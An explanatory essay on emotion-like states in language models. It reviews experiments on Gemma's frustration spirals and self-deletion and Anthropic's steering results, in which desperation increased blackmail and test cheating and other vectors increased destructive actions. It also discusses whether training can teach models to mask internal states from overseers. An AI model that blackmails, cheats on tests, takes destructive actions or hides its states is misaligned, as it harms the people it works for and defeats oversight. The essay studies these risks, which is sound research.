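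Reply length is unlikely to explain the result in Gemma 3, because in one set of tests by Soligo and colleagues, replies averaged 447 words before DPO and 433 afterwards. They found that internal readings also fell, which doesn't contradict ebt005 because the two experiments used different models and measured different things.

Gemma 4, Google's next generation, did not need this kind of repair. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, Dhoot and Shah (2026) found that its frustration still rose with repeated rejection but stayed far below Gemma 3's, and it never deleted itself. When they replaced each model's first six replies with frustrated ones, Gemma 4 calmed down but Gemma 3 stayed frustrated. They don't know what Google changed, and they didn't test whether Gemma 4 was less cautious.

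In Gemma 4, the visible replies became more frustrated while the written reasoning stayed dispassionate. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both. The error bars were wide, and written reasoning doesn't directly show a model's activations. Still, the Gemma result suggests that a model can express more distress than its reasoning shows, as well as less.

### Masking or cheap insurance?

Anthropic argues that a model trained to suppress emotional expression may learn a form of deception that spreads to other behaviour, and would prefer models that express emotional states openly. Soligo and colleagues call suppression after training "a problematic strategy", even though they showed it worked on Gemma. They doubt that Gemma can strategically mask its internal states but worry that a more capable model could. Hidden anger at a user, for example, might then influence the model's actions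 without any warning in its text. They also doubt that the right amount of emotion for a model is zero.

Shah calls training that reduces distress "cheap insurance". A model that quickly resorts to deleting itself is a bad product whether or not it feels anything, and if it does turn out to have experiences, developers will be glad they acted. The argument depends on the training taking little effort and having few side effects. It used little data and barely affected general ability, but it weakened resistance to misleading arguments. A drop in refusals would be a much more serious side effect.

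The two sides disagree mainly about how far to trust a fix applied after the problem appears. Soligo and colleagues agree that distress spirals are worth preventing, and Dhoot and Shah cite training a model merely to stop voicing frustration as an example of bad training. One reader of *Gemma Needs Help* pointed to research in which people trained to suppress anxious or angry thoughts had fewer of them months later. As the reader noted, avoiding a thought is different from thinking it and keeping quiet, and it's unclear how to separate the two in a language model.

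Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants the model to have, says that "fear distorts judgment" and that someone anxious about failing often behaves worse than someone self-assured who responds to reasons. The company wants Claude to be secure enough to ask what a user intends, admit uncertainty and object when something seems wrong, so on this view security supports caution. But the constitution also opposes masking or suppressing negative states, and says that Claude should not pretend to be calmer than it is.

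The passage gives a design goal and a generalisation about people, not an experimental result. It is mainly about fear for oneself, such as fear of failure or of being shut down. Anthropic's finding that desperation increased blackmail fits that concern. But Anthropic also found that subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail and that adding "peaceful" increased destructive actions, and these findings don't fit a broader claim that less fear means better judgment. A model could worry less about being replaced and still worry about deleting someone's work. Anthropic asks for something like this in the constitution, where it writes that Claude should care about the consequences of its actions without excessive anxiety.

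### Gentle regulation also changes choices

People can reduce an emotion without removing it by thinking about a situation differently, which psychologists call reappraisal. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues tested this in *Thinking like a trader selectively reduces individuals' loss aversion* (2009). They used sweating to measure people's arousal as they gambled, and found that a dollar lost produced more arousal on average than a dollar gained. People with a larger difference were also more loss averse. When participants deliberately took a broader perspective, as a trader might, both the difference in arousal and their loss aversion decreased.

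A small change of this kind can reverse a decision. Someone who weighs losses 1.4 times as heavily as gains would refuse the earlier gamble of winning $20 or losing $15, but they would accept it if they weighed losses only 1.2 times as heavily. The perspective changed people's choices without a brain injury or a drug such as propranolol, so developers shouldn't assume that a gentle method won't affect caution.

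Later evidence is mixed. In *Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals*, a similar strategy raised the average share that people invested from 42% to 45% but did not significantly change their earnings. *Why Do We Take Risks?* cites research suggesting that people who habitually use reappraisal are less sensitive to both the probability and the size of possible losses. That would weaken their judgment as well as their caution, but the paper also says that the link between how people usually regulate emotion and their risk-taking is not fully established.

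Hiding an emotion may have the opposite effect. *Heightened aversion to risk and loss in depressed patients* found that patients who relied more on suppression (holding back the outward signs of a feeling) were more loss averse. It also cites an experiment in which people who used reappraisal took more risks and people who used suppression took fewer. If models worked similarly, a model that merely masked its distress might keep its caution, while one whose distress had decreased might become bolder. Finding that a model was still cautious after training would then be weak evidence that the training had removed its distress.

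Soligo and colleagues used reassuring prompts that resemble reappraisal, telling Gemma that finding a solution and proving a puzzle impossible were "both wins". This reduced its average frustration score from 4.3 to 2, although 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. Giving Gemma dangerous and safe requests, with and without this reassurance, would be an easy way to test whether the reassurance also makes it less cautious.

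### Alternatives to removing distress altogether

A developer could cap an emotion reading instead of removing it. If v is the emotion vector, with length 1, and k is the highest reading allowed, then

h' = h − max(0, h·v − k)v

Readings below k stay as they are, and higher ones fall to k. The table uses invented fear readings and a cap of 4.

| | Ordinary request | Risky command | Distress spiral |
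|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Cap at 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting 4 | −3 | −1 | 5 |

The cap limits the spiral and preserves the difference between the ordinary request and the risky command. Ablation removes that difference. Subtraction preserves it but pushes both readings below zero and leaves the spiral higher than the cap does. However, a cap could give a dangerous dose and a lethal one the same reading of 4. The Gemma experiments did not include a cap, although DPO could be used for a similar effect, with training pairs that favor mildly frustrated replies over breakdowns instead of calm replies over mildly frustrated ones.

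Anthropic's tests better support reducing only desperation, which increased both blackmail and cheating. This would preserve the model's nervousness, which may restrain it. But reducing desperation alone is difficult, because similar emotions have similar vectors and subtracting too much of a vector can add an opposite state. Anthropic also suggests teaching models not to associate failed software tests with desperation. That would target the situation where the problem arises and leave the model's other responses to danger unchanged.

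Strengthening rigor and deliberation would add a source of caution without removing an emotion. In Mythos Preview, vectors for traits such as perfectionism reduced destructive actions, much as the vector for frustration did. Strengthening these traits looks like the safest first step for coding agents. It may help less with a model that has already reasoned its way to blackmail, because more deliberation could produce a better blackmail plan.

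Anthropic proposes adding more examples of resilience and composure to the text that models first learn from, which could prevent the problem earlier. For Gemma, later training may matter more. When Soligo and colleagues had models continue replies to number puzzles from a neutral starting point, high frustration appeared in 2% of continuations from the base Gemma model and 6% after its assistant training. The rate was zero in the assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo. Examples of someone noticing a real problem, calming down and then dealing with it would be better than examples of someone who is never troubled, because they would also teach recovery, which DPO did not.

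Monitoring doesn't change the model, so it carries the least risk to caution, but it doesn't reduce distress by itself. Developers could combine it with any of the other methods if they keep some emotion readings out of training. They could then compare those readings, and the model's responses to matched safe and dangerous requests, before and after a change.
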